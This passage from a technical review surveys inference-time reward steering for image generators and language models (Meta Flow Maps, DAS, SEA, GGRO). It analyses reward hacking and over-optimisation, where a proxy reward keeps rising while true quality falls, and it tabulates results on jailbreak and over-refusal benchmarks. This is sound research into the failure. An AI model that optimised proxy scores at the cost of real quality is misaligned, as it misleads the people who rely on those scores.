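Here t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture X₁. If half the possible finished pictures would score 0 and half would score 4, the value is 3.3, whereas RE-Control's value network would predict the plain average of 2. The best outcomes dominate because of the exponential. The generator normally moves the picture with a velocity b_t(x), and guidance changes this to

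b_t(x) + (σ_t²/2) ∇V_t(x)

where σ_t is a known noise level. With the exact value function, this would sample from the tilted distribution.

The expectation over possible finished pictures is difficult to compute. A common shortcut is to score the average of those pictures, but that average, like a soft embedding, may not resemble any real example. In *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) trained a network that turns a half-finished picture into a possible finished one in a single evaluation. Different random inputs give different finished pictures. The method scores N of them, takes the logarithm of the average of e^r, where r is each picture's score, and differentiates the result with respect to the half-finished picture.

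One experiment tested the idea on handwritten digits, with a reward whose target was 10% ones, 10% threes, 20% fives, 20% sevens and 40% nines. The shortcut produced far too many nines. Meta Flow Maps came closer to the target proportions as N increased.

### A near goal: better pictures of a tabby cat

Potaptchik and colleagues then steered a generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The generator takes a class label, not a text prompt, so the prompt affects the image only through the reward model. They set the class to tabby cat and rewarded images that matched a prompt for a high-quality photograph of a tabby cat. They used three reward models, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2, one at a time.

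Even with N = 1, guidance reached a higher reward than best-of-1,000 and, by the researchers' own count, needed only 1,250 network evaluations per image instead of 251,000.

To check for over-optimisation, they scored the steered pictures with the two reward models not used for steering. No score got worse, whichever model was used for steering, and many improved substantially. Pictures steered with HPS v2 scored higher on PickScore than the best-of-1,000 pictures did, and pictures steered with PickScore also beat the best-of-1,000 pictures on HPS v2.

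This is encouraging, though HPS v2 and PickScore are closely related. Sargood and colleagues give an example in which one candidate scores higher than another on every proxy reward but lower on the true reward, so agreement between proxies doesn't guarantee quality. The goal was also about as near as possible, since the generator was already making tabby cats.

The experiment had another feature that matters for more distant goals. The computed pushes were often much larger than the generator's own velocity, and following them accurately would have required much smaller sampling steps. Potaptchik and colleagues therefore rescaled every push to the length of that velocity:

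b_t(x) + ‖b_t(x)‖ ∇V_t(x) / ‖∇V_t(x)‖

They note that this rescaling distorts the size of the push but not its direction. It also gives every prompt about the same steering budget of 250 steps, with a push as strong as the generator's own movement. The push doesn't weaken when the image already satisfies the prompt, and it can't grow when the prompt asks for something very different. With N = 1, multiplying the reward by 5 has no effect because the rescaling cancels it.

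### Fifty pairs of class and prompt

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward* (ICML 2026) tests more distant goals with the sampler from Potaptchik and colleagues. The generator receives one ImageNet class, and the reward model receives a prompt for another. The study covers 50 such pairs and measures how far apart the two classes in each pair are by CLIP text distance, the distance between CLIP's representations of the two descriptions.

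When the two classes are close, steering can change the animal in the image. With the generator set to panda and the prompt asking for a lion, an image classifier not used in the steering gave "lion" a probability of 0.81.

Past a certain text distance, the reward stays high but the pictures do poorly on other measures. They score 0.34 on HPS v2, the steering reward, which is close to the score when class and prompt match. Two held-out classifiers assign the prompted class a probability of only about 0.14. The pictures' ImageReward score is −0.71, compared with +0.30 for matched pairs. The pictures are also far from both the original and the prompted class in the feature space of DINOv2, a network that represents images as vectors. The same pattern appears when PickScore is the steering reward.

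A probability of 0.14 is still far above the 0.001 expected from a random guess among ImageNet's classes. If 0.14 is an average, it could mean that every picture has a few features of the prompted class, or that about one in seven succeeds and the rest fail completely. Either way, a user who watched only HPS v2 scores could not tell these pictures from successful ones.

The study treats all four checks (the two classifiers, ImageReward and DINOv2) as proxies rather than ground truth, and notes that they share a "CLIP-style pretraining ecosystem". Any errors they share with the steering reward would make them too lenient, so their rejection of the distant pictures is more convincing than the classifier's approval of the panda-to-lion result. This is a case study of a single generative setup, so the threshold may differ for another generator.

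The study also tries steering by r + λπ, where π is a classifier-based measure of whether the image belongs to a valid class and λ is its weight. A larger λ preserves the class better but lowers the steering reward. The study describes this as a trade-off rather than a fix. A recognisable panda is better than an unrecognisable image, but it still doesn't match the prompt.

### Why one budget can suit some prompts and fail others

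The 50-pair study varies the distance of the goal but not the number of steps, so it can't show when more steps stop improving quality. It does show that the same kind of steering can succeed or fail depending on the prompt, and that the final reward may not reveal which happened. A steering strength chosen on pairs such as panda and lion could therefore look safe on every other pair when judged by reward, even if it fails on some of them.

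The distant pictures might have needed stronger steering to reach the prompted class, or weaker steering to remain good pictures of the original class. Too little steering is an incomplete explanation, because their reward was already close to the matched value and had little room to improve. Running the same pairs at several strengths would show whether the prompted class ever appears.

Distance can cause failure even when the reward model is perfect. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) analyses guidance that estimates each push from a single possible finished picture. In its simplest case, the generator's outputs follow a bell curve. With a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a reward of −(x − a)², where a is the goal, the exact tilt moves the average output to 0.67a and reduces the variance to 0.33. Single-sample guidance moves the average to 1.08a, past the goal, and reduces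 the variance to 0.14.

If the goal is at 1, the two averages differ by 0.41, which is less than one standard deviation of the exact tilt. If it is at 10, they differ by 4.1, or about seven standard deviations. The same setting therefore gives plausible outputs for the near goal, but for the distant one it gives outputs that an exact tilt would almost never produce. This reward gets steeper with distance, but a learned reward may not, and rescaling the pushes would change the numbers.

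Drawing more samples per push yields only slow gains. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k samples can shift the outputs by at most a constant times √(log k). Potaptchik and colleagues prove that the error of their method with N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the constant in that bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is large for images.

A different problem arises when the goal belongs to a separate cluster of outputs. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider two equally common clusters and a reward that is lower by R everywhere in the wrong one. An exact tilt of strength λ gives the right cluster with probability 1/(1 + e^−λR), which is 95% when λR = 3. Guidance reaches it only half the time, however many samples it uses, because a reward that is flat within each cluster has no gradient. Best-of-n succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 97% for n = 5, because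 half the ordinary outputs are already right. It would therefore help little if the goal were a lion and the generator made only pandas.

Timing probably matters as well. When Potaptchik and colleagues sampled several finished images from the same noisy image at t = 0.2, the results varied but kept the same general content. At t = 0.4 they were nearly identical. Steering that has to change the class may therefore have to succeed very early. Later steering can still adjust textures and details, which might raise the reward without producing the requested object.

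### Choosing among several candidates

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, combine guidance with selection. Their method, Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), aims at the tilted distribution with the reward divided by a constant α, so a smaller α means a stronger tilt. It develops several candidate pictures in parallel:

1. Each candidate takes a denoising step with a push from the reward gradient.
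2. DAS weights the candidates by their predicted reward and by how well they fit the pretrained generator's distribution.
3. It resamples them, so that candidates with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights tend to disappear.

The second step penalises a candidate that the gradient has moved to a state the generator would rarely produce. With unlimited candidates, the procedure would sample exactly from the tilted distribution. Ordinary versions of this technique, Sequential Monte Carlo, often need thousands of candidates, which takes too much computation for image models.

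DAS needs fewer because it uses tempering. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) explains that DAS multiplies the reward by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during sampling, because reward predictions from very noisy images are unreliable. Dandapanthula and Boffi arrive at a similar schedule for plain guidance. In the bell-curve example, their schedule starts at a third of full strength and corrects the overshoot exactly. They also tried it on FLUX with a reward for blueness. Ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while the weaker start left the fox orange and turned its sweater and the background blue.

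Kim and colleagues compared DAS with gradient guidance and fine-tuning on a small diffusion model whose outputs form several clusters. Fine-tuning covered only some of the clusters in the tilted target distribution, and guidance based on the average predicted output achieved low rewards. DAS covered every cluster and came closest to the target overall.

They conclude that approximate guidance tends to under-optimise, whereas Dandapanthula and Boffi find that it over-optimises. These results are compatible because the two groups studied different approximations and different rewards, and inaccurate guidance can either miss the goal or overshoot it.

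Kim and colleagues report that, on Stable Diffusion v1.5, DAS scored higher than all the fine-tuning methods they tested on Aesthetic Score and PickScore, without losing variety or performance on rewards it had not optimised. In a harder test with a limited number of reward queries, DAS improved both the target reward and the unoptimised rewards by up to 20%, while existing methods lowered the unoptimised rewards.

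Potaptchik and colleagues object that Sequential Monte Carlo needs too many candidates to be practical. In a two-dimensional test, their method with two to four samples per push beat an earlier Sequential Monte Carlo sampler with 4,096 candidates. That sampler lacked the tempering used in DAS, so the result doesn't show how their method compares with DAS.

Neither group tested a range of goal distances. DAS may struggle with a distant goal if none of its candidates is heading towards it, because resampling can only copy candidates that already exist. Tempering also makes the reward weakest while the image's general content is taking shape. If DAS does struggle, it will probably produce an ordinary picture with a low reward, which a user would notice more easily than a bad picture with a high reward.

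## Rewriting token scores or inserting single tokens: a harmful and a helpful use of the gradient

Researchers have also combined reward gradients with selection in ordinary left-to-right language models. SEA (Simple Energy Adaptation) starts from a complete response and adjusts the scores of all its tokens over many gradient steps. GGRO (Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization) uses the gradient only to propose single tokens where the model is uncertain, and the model writes everything else. SEA did worse than no steering in half of the tests in the GGRO paper. GGRO's accuracy kept rising up to the largest budget tested.

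### SEA: noisy steps on every token

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, aim at the same kind of reward-tilted distribution as image guidance does. For a response y to a fixed prompt, the logarithm of its target probability is, up to a constant,

log π(y) + α r(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the generator gives the response, r(y) is its reward and α is the weight of the reward. For their smallest model, Yuan and colleagues use α = 10, so one extra point of reward makes up for a response being e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less probable.

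SEA begins with a response from the generator and the logits behind it, ψ. Each step changes the logits at every position at once:

ψ ← ψ + η ∇[log π(y) + α r(y)] + ε

Here y is the text produced by the current logits and ε is Gaussian noise. The straight-through method lets the gradient pass through the choice of tokens.

The noise makes this a form of Langevin dynamics, a technique for drawing samples from a distribution. With the right amount of noise, the steps eventually produce samples from the target distribution instead of climbing to a nearby maximum, and further steps only produce more such samples. In theory, a longer run therefore shouldn't over-optimise any more than the target distribution does. This guarantee doesn't quite cover SEA, because it requires noise with a variance of 2η, whereas the published algorithm adds noise with a variance of 1 at any step size, and the implementation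 uses the Adam optimiser. Yuan and colleagues also usually stop before the process would converge.

SEA runs four of these processes in parallel from different starting responses. It restricts the search to the k tokens to which the generator assigns the highest probability at each position, with k = 10 for safety and truthfulness and k = 1,000 for mathematics. The edited text can break off or repeat itself, so SEA ends by prompting the generator to revise it.

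The table shows some of their results. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and MATH contains competition problems. The "base" models were trained on example responses, while the "instruct" model was also trained on human preferences.

| Test | Generator | Unsteered | Best-of-64 | SEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench, harmful responses (lower is better) | Llama 1B base | 66.0% | 43.9% | 5.6% |
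| AdvBench, harmful responses (lower is better) | Llama 8B base | 14.4% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | Llama 1B base | 59% | 78% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | Llama 8B base | 62% | 72% | 76% |
| GSM8K, correct answers | Llama 1B instruct | 32.0% | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| MATH, correct answers | Llama 1B instruct | 27.5% | 16.0% | 32.0% |

SEA's gains over no steering on AdvBench and GSM8K are far too large to be due to chance. Its gain on MATH could be, since it is nine problems out of 200, or about one standard error. Best-of-N with N = 8 had an average reward of 4.84 on MATH, below the 6.19 of the unsteered responses, which is very unlikely if both came from the same distribution. The two probably used different sampling settings, so the table may exaggerate SEA's lead over best-of-N on MATH.

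The AdvBench figures are weak evidence of writing quality, because the classifier checks only for harm and would normally pass a garbled response. Much of the improvement also came without the reward gradient. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reward from the update, the 1B model's harmful rate still fell from 66.0% to 19.6%. They attribute this to the noise, which lets SEA explore more responses. The revision step may also have helped by giving the generator another chance to refuse, but they didn't test this in their ablation.

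### Ten steps against fifty

In Yuan and colleagues' tests of the 8B model on AdvBench, adding parallel runs with different starting points reduced harmful responses much more than adding steps. With four runs, the harmful rate was 4.04% after 10 steps and 3.85% after 50, a difference of one response in 520. With one run and 10 steps, the rate was 6.73%, or 14 more harmful responses than with four runs and 10 steps.

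In plots of individual runs, the reward levelled off after 30 to 60 steps on AdvBench and after about 80 on MATH. The plots don't include an external quality measure, so they can't show a turning point in quality.

To check for over-optimisation, Yuan and colleagues used three outside language models to judge the finished responses. SEA's win rates were between 90% and 93%, while best-of-N never exceeded 76%, even with N = 256. This is good evidence that SEA can improve responses by more than a harm classifier measures.

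Their other check is less convincing. They report a KL divergence from the original generator of 3.91 for SEA and 3.86 for best-of-128, and conclude that SEA's reward hacking is no more severe. The best-of-128 figure matches the formula log N − (N−1)/N, which gives the divergence for a whole response. But in an example they analyse position by position, SEA's divergence is around 5 at most positions and close to 8 near the end. Those values should add up to far more than 3.91 over the response, so 3.91 is probably an average per token. If so, SEA moved much further from the generator than best-of-128 did.

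### GGRO: one proposed token per segment

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) divides a response into short segments and improves each one before starting the next.

1. The generator writes its most probable token at each position until the entropy of the next choice exceeds a threshold. This gives the first version of the segment.
2. The reward model scores the text, and its gradient predicts how the score would change if a different token stood at the start of the segment. GGRO picks the token with the best prediction.
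3. The generator starts the segment again from that token and continues until its entropy crosses the threshold again.
4. GGRO repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has S versions.
5. The reward model scores all S versions, and GGRO keeps the best one.

The entropy threshold is 1.5 for safety and helpfulness and 2.0 for reasoning. An entropy of 1.5 corresponds to an even choice among about 4.5 tokens, and 2.0 to about 7.4 tokens.

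Suppose a segment begins with "Sure", and the gradient is 1.2 for "However", 0.4 for "Well" and −0.3 for "Here". GGRO would choose "However", and the generator would write a new continuation from there. (The formulas printed in both papers have signs that would lower the reward, but both texts describe raising it.)

The prediction can be badly wrong, because a gradient describes small changes and replacing a whole word is a large one. In GGRO, a bad prediction usually wastes only one version, since the reward model scores the resulting text before GGRO keeps it. In SEA, a bad update can affect every word in the response, and the next update starts from the logits it changed.

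### SEA in a rival's tests

Lin and Zhang compared the methods on Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. HEx-PHI contains harmful requests, and in this test each response already began with "Sure, I can help with that." XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless questions. For HH-RLHF, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 150 responses from 1 to 10. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro test reasoning and knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

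| Generator | Test | Unsteered | SEA | Best-of-64 | GGRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | HEx-PHI, successful attacks (lower is better) | 54.0% | 42.2% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| 8B | XSTest, refusals (lower is better) | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 8B | HH-RLHF, judge's score | 8.03 | 7.34 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| 8B | ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 84.0% | 87.8% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| 8B | MMLU-Pro, accuracy | 44.1% | 49.9% | 52.5% | 54.0% |
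| 3B | HEx-PHI, successful attacks (lower is better) | 67.8% | 64.1% | 65.9% | 59.4% |
| 3B | XSTest, refusals (lower is better) | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 3B | HH-RLHF, judge's score | 7.66 | 6.89 | 8.11 | 8.11 |
| 3B | ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 80.0% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| 3B | MMLU-Pro, accuracy | 39.5% | 30.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

SEA does better than no steering in five rows and worse in the other five. Four of its five improvements are with the 8B model. Its largest loss in accuracy is on MMLU-Pro with the 3B model, where it answers about 18 fewer of the 210 questions correctly. Both results vary by only about one percentage point between runs, so that variation doesn't explain the loss.

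Lin and Zhang's explanation is that updating the logits directly often makes the text incoherent, and that a weaker generator is less able to repair it during revision. This fits the lower HH-RLHF scores and the larger losses with the 3B model. But they don't report SEA's rewards in this comparison, so the losses could come from over-optimisation or from an optimiser that failed to raise the reward. They also don't test whether fewer steps would have prevented the losses.

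These numbers come from Lin and Zhang, who developed a competing method. They tuned the methods they compared, but the settings they list for SEA don't include k or the softmax temperature, both of which Yuan and colleagues call crucial. SEA matches or beats best-of-64 in every row of Yuan and colleagues' results above, but loses to it in nine of the ten rows here. Different reward models can't fully explain the discrepancy, because Lin and Zhang's 3B tests use the same one as Yuan and colleagues' main experiments. The generators and most of the benchmarks differ, so both sets of results could be accurate.

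GGRO's advantage over best-of-64 is clear only on HEx-PHI. On HH-RLHF with the 8B model, Gemini picked GGRO's response 45.3% of the time and best-of-64's 44.7%. But GGRO was much faster on long answers, taking 367 minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64.

Updating all the logits can work well if the method checks the result. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete draft and takes gradient steps on all its logits to raise both the reward and the text's probability. It then uses only the first token of the edited draft. If that token differs from the original, the generator writes a new continuation from it, and the method keeps the new token only if the reward is higher.

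With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 71.2% to 80.4%, compared with 77.8% for best-of-8. On AMC competition problems, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 56.8%, compared with 55.9% for best-of-8. These leads over best-of-8 are small, but the gradient did improve the proposals, since the method rejected only 29% of its new tokens for failing to raise the reward. The expected rejection rate for eight unguided samples is 66%, because the k-th sample has a 1/k chance of beating all the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of continuations, not the number of gradient steps, so they don't show whether extra steps eventually lower accuracy.

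### Accuracy on MMLU-Pro as the budget grows

Lin and Zhang also used the 8B generator to test best-of-N and GGRO with increasing computing time on MMLU-Pro, which has checkable answers. As N rose from 2 to 48, best-of-N's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense. GGRO's accuracy rose at every setting as S increased from 1 to 8, while its reward rose moderately and then levelled off.

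Other evidence supports the decline with best-of-N. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, found that its performance can decline with more computation on tasks with checkable answers. This decline appeared at a smaller budget with general reward models than with one they had trained specifically for mathematics.

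In Yuan and colleagues' MATH test, raising N from 8 to 64 increased the reward from 4.84 to 7.41 but lowered accuracy from 19.5% to 16.0%, a loss of only seven problems. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.0% over the same range. Scores can also stay above the unsteered baseline after passing their peak. In Lin and Zhang's main MMLU-Pro results for the 8B model, best-of-64 still scored 8.4 points higher than no steering.

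In GGRO, S counts versions of a segment rather than gradient steps in the usual sense, so the method's steady improvement as S rises is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that more optimisation eventually lowers quality. In the published algorithm, the first version contains no gradient-chosen token, so S = 8 means seven proposals followed by a selection. When Lin and Zhang sampled the versions from the generator without using the gradient, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 52.9%, compared with 54.0% for the full method and 44.1% without steering. Selection alone therefore accounts for 8.8 of the 9.9 points gained. The gradient matters more on HEx-PHI, where removing it raised the rate of successful attacks from 26% to 38%.

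Lin and Zhang suggest that GGRO resists reward hacking because it chooses among fewer than ten versions, which keeps it away from the extreme scores where the reward model is least reliable. But it repeats this choice at every segment. In their safety tests, inserted tokens make up about 10% of the text, or roughly 25 tokens in a 256-token response. For the variant without a gradient, the best-of-N formula allows a KL divergence of up to log 8 − 7/8 = 1.2 per segment, or up to 30 over 25 segments, compared with 2.9 for best-of-48. A small S therefore doesn't guarantee that the text stays close to what the generator would normally write.

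The plateau in reward is better evidence that GGRO limits over-optimisation, but it complicates the comparison with best-of-N. GGRO may never have reached the rewards at which best-of-N's accuracy began to fall. It may also have run out of new versions to try. The published algorithm picks both the inserted token and the continuation deterministically, so once the gradient leads to the same token again, the same versions recur and increasing S produces no new ones.

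Chance is a smaller concern, though not a negligible one. This experiment used only MMLU-Pro's validation questions, which were only some of the 210 questions in the main comparison. Even with all 210, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.4 points. If S = 2, 3, 5 and 8 were equally accurate, their results would still come out in rising order one time in 24.

Accuracy could also start to fall beyond S = 8, or sooner with a different generator and reward model. Lin and Zhang used S = 8 on every benchmark with the 8B generator, but S = 3 on HH-RLHF and ARC-Challenge with the 3B generator. They don't explain the lower setting. They may have chosen it to save time or because larger values stopped helping.

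## Why quality turns down, and why the step differs between datasets

Small gradient steps keep raising the proxy reward, but quality starts to fall once the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest is more than 90 degrees from the direction that would improve quality fastest. This condition helps in judging the possible reasons why quality turns down sooner on some datasets than on others, though most of these reasons still lack direct evidence.

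### The 90-degree condition

Write Q(x) for the true quality of the output at x, and suppose that it changes smoothly with x. One gradient step of size η then changes quality by approximately

Q(x + η∇R) − Q(x) ≈ η ∇Q · ∇R = η ‖∇Q‖ ‖∇R‖ cos φ

The dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and φ is the angle between the two gradients. Quality rises while φ is below 90 degrees and falls once it is above, because the cosine changes from positive to negative at 90 degrees.

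A reward model can be inaccurate and still be useful. If its gradient points 80 degrees away from the direction that improves quality fastest, a step along it still improves quality at 17% of the rate of an equally long step in the best direction. But this leaves little margin before steps stop helping, and in high dimensions the angle may be close to 90 degrees from the start. Two random directions among the 65,536 noise values of the image model FLUX are typically within about a quarter of a degree of perpendicular. If most of the reward gradient is unrelated to quality, a small harmful component is enough to make the next step lower quality.

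The approximation ignores the curvature of Q. Near a peak, a finite step also reduces quality by overshooting, so quality can start to fall slightly before the angle reaches 90 degrees.

For image guidance, *Steepest Guidance* (2026) gives an exact formula for the total change in expected reward. The change equals the inner product of each push with the gradient of the expected final reward, averaged over the guided samples and summed over the sampling process. The formula holds for any reward, including true quality, so guidance lowers quality exactly when the inner products computed for true quality add up to a negative number. The KL divergence from the generator's normal behaviour depends on the squared length of the pushes, not their direction, so a useless push adds as much divergence as a useful one of the same length.

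### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an answer has only two properties. The first, x, is how fully it covers the question, with 1 being ideal. The second, y, is how much it flatters the user, with 0 being ideal. Quality and the proxy reward are

Q = −(x − 1)²/2 − y²/2

R = −(x − 1)²/2 + e·y

The reward model scores coverage correctly but wrongly rewards flattery, and e measures how strongly. With a step size of 0.2, each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap in x and adds 0.2e to y. The table shows three runs, all starting at y = 0. The first two start at x = 0 and the third at x = 0.7.

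| Step | Quality, e = 0.2 | Proxy, e = 0.2 | Quality, e = 0.5 | Proxy, e = 0.5 | Quality, e = 0.2, near start | Proxy, e = 0.2, near start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| 1 | −0.321 | −0.312 | −0.325 | −0.270 | −0.030 | −0.021 |
| 2 | −0.208 | −0.189 | −0.225 | −0.105 | −0.022 | −0.002 |
| 3 | −0.138 | −0.107 | −0.176 | 0.019 | **−0.019** | 0.012 |
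| 4 | −0.097 | −0.052 | **−0.164** | 0.116 | −0.020 | 0.024 |
| 5 | −0.074 | −0.014 | −0.179 | 0.196 | −0.025 | 0.035 |
| 6 | −0.063 | 0.014 | −0.214 | 0.266 | −0.032 | 0.045 |
| 7 | **−0.061** | 0.034 | −0.267 | 0.328 | −0.041 | 0.054 |
| 8 | −0.065 | 0.050 | −0.334 | 0.386 | −0.052 | 0.063 |
| 10 | −0.086 | 0.074 | −0.506 | 0.494 | −0.081 | 0.079 |

The reward model's score rises at every step in all three runs, but quality peaks at step 7 in the first run, at step 4 when the reward model is more mistaken, and at step 3 when the answer starts out nearly complete.

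The inner product of the two gradients is (1 − x)² − e·y. The first term is the real improvement still available, which shrinks with every step. The second is the harm from extra flattery, which grows. In the first run, the angle between the gradients is 11 degrees at the start, 80 at step 6 and 97 at step 7, so the eighth step is the first to lower quality. Quality falls then because the answer has little left to gain from the part the reward model gets right. The reward model is no worse at step 7 than at step 0, since its mistake about flattery was there from the start.

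If a user chose seven steps based on the first run and applied that number to the other two, the second answer would lose almost a third of the improvement it had made by step 4, and the third would fall back almost to its starting quality.

### Running into a limit

Quality can also turn down when the angle between the two gradients never changes. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied small decision problems, such as an agent crossing a grid, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. Both rewards in these problems are linear functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so both gradients are constant. But these frequencies have limits, and optimisation changes direction when it reaches one.

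For example, suppose the true reward is x − 0.5y, the proxy is x + y, and x can't exceed 1. The gradients are 72 degrees apart. Starting from (0, 0), gradient ascent on the proxy moves diagonally to (1, 1), which raises the true reward from 0 to 0.5. After that only y can increase, so the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls by 0.5 for every unit of y.

Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments across a wide range of such problems. The drop was less common when the angle between the two rewards was small. They also derived a rule for when to stop optimising. If the angle is at most θ, optimisation stops once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the example, sin 72° is 0.95 and the rate drops to 0.71 at the limit, so optimisation stops there. The rule prevented every decline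 in their experiments, but it is conservative and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

Something similar may happen in text steering. A token's probability can't exceed 1, so once steering has settled the most important tokens, further steps can only change the others. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Curves fitted to best-of-N and reinforcement learning

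Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment produced the best-known formulas for how quality rises and then falls. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy.

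The amount of optimisation, d, was measured as the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. The gold score was set to 0 at the start and followed a different formula for each method. Setting each formula's derivative to zero gives the values in the last two columns.

| Method | Gold score | Best d | Gold score at the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-N | d(α − βd) | α/2β | α²/4β |
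| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | β e^(α/β − 1) |

α sets the initial gain and β the eventual decline. For both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the location of the peak depends only on the ratio α/β. The best-of-N peak is at d = α/2β, though a caption in the paper gives this as its height. Raising α/β from 2 to 4 moves the best d from 1 to 2 for best-of-N and from 2.7 to 20 for reinforcement learning.

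Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimisation. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and for reinforcement learning α hardly changed with proxy size, so the formula implies that a larger proxy gives a later and higher peak.

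Ordinary random error doesn't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both with bell-curve distributions and an average of zero. Then the expected true reward at a given proxy score is

proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of real improvement, however high the score goes. The proxy increasingly overestimates quality, but quality never declines. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports this growing overestimation in robot control, where larger values of N increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores. Quality falls only if the errors take another form. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to out-of-distribution outputs. For example, a reward model might learn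 that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and the gold score on a single prompt can follow a very different pattern. One test question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With N = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With N = 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge.

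### No fit to gradient steering so far

Gao and colleagues didn't test gradient steering, and no one appears to have published a fit of their formulas to it. The closest studies either test other methods or don't include a quality curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which need no separate reward model. It replaces the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

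*Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2024) tracks images over repeated rounds of gradient guidance. The reward rose and then levelled off, while the images became more abstract. But the reward came from a network with a randomly initialised final layer, so it did not measure quality, and there was no reason to expect quality to improve at first.

Fitting the formulas to steering would require knowing how d grows with the number of steps. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d was roughly proportional to steps. Nobody has established such a relation for EntRGi or RE-Control. EntRGi also tested only five settings, with noisy results, which would be too few to choose between the formulas.

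A more recent study adds the amount of preference data to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a generator choosing among responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimisation beyond a K of about log(pM) can't bring further gains because the data contain too little information to support them. The bound allows a plateau after that point as well as a fall, so it limits the height of the peak without proving that there is a decline.

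More data raises the data limit only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and the peak gold score was nearly linear in √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. These tests covered best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, and again did not include gradient steering.

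### When a rise and fall is inevitable

Khalaf and colleagues derive the shape of the quality curve from how true reward varies with a response's rank under the proxy. Let u be the percentile of a response's proxy score among the generator's ordinary responses, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the average true reward at that percentile. Best-of-N picks a response at percentile u with probability density N u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows.

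Their theorem covers methods that steadily shift probability towards higher percentiles as one setting increases. For these methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once, depending on the slope of r at the two ends.

| r(u) at the lowest percentiles | r(u) at the highest percentiles | True reward as optimisation gets stronger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Rises | Improves steadily |
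| Rises | Falls | Improves, then declines |
| Falls | Rises | Declines, then improves |
| Falls | Falls | Declines from the start |

Suppose a response at percentile u of the proxy reward has true reward r(u) = u − u⁸/2. True reward rises up to the 82nd percentile and then drops, because the proxy overrates the responses at the very top. Under best-of-N, the average true reward rises from 0.44 at N = 1 to 0.64 at N = 6, then falls to 0.54 at N = 64. In this sense, a rise and fall is inevitable if the proxy ranks poor responses sensibly but misorders the best ones.

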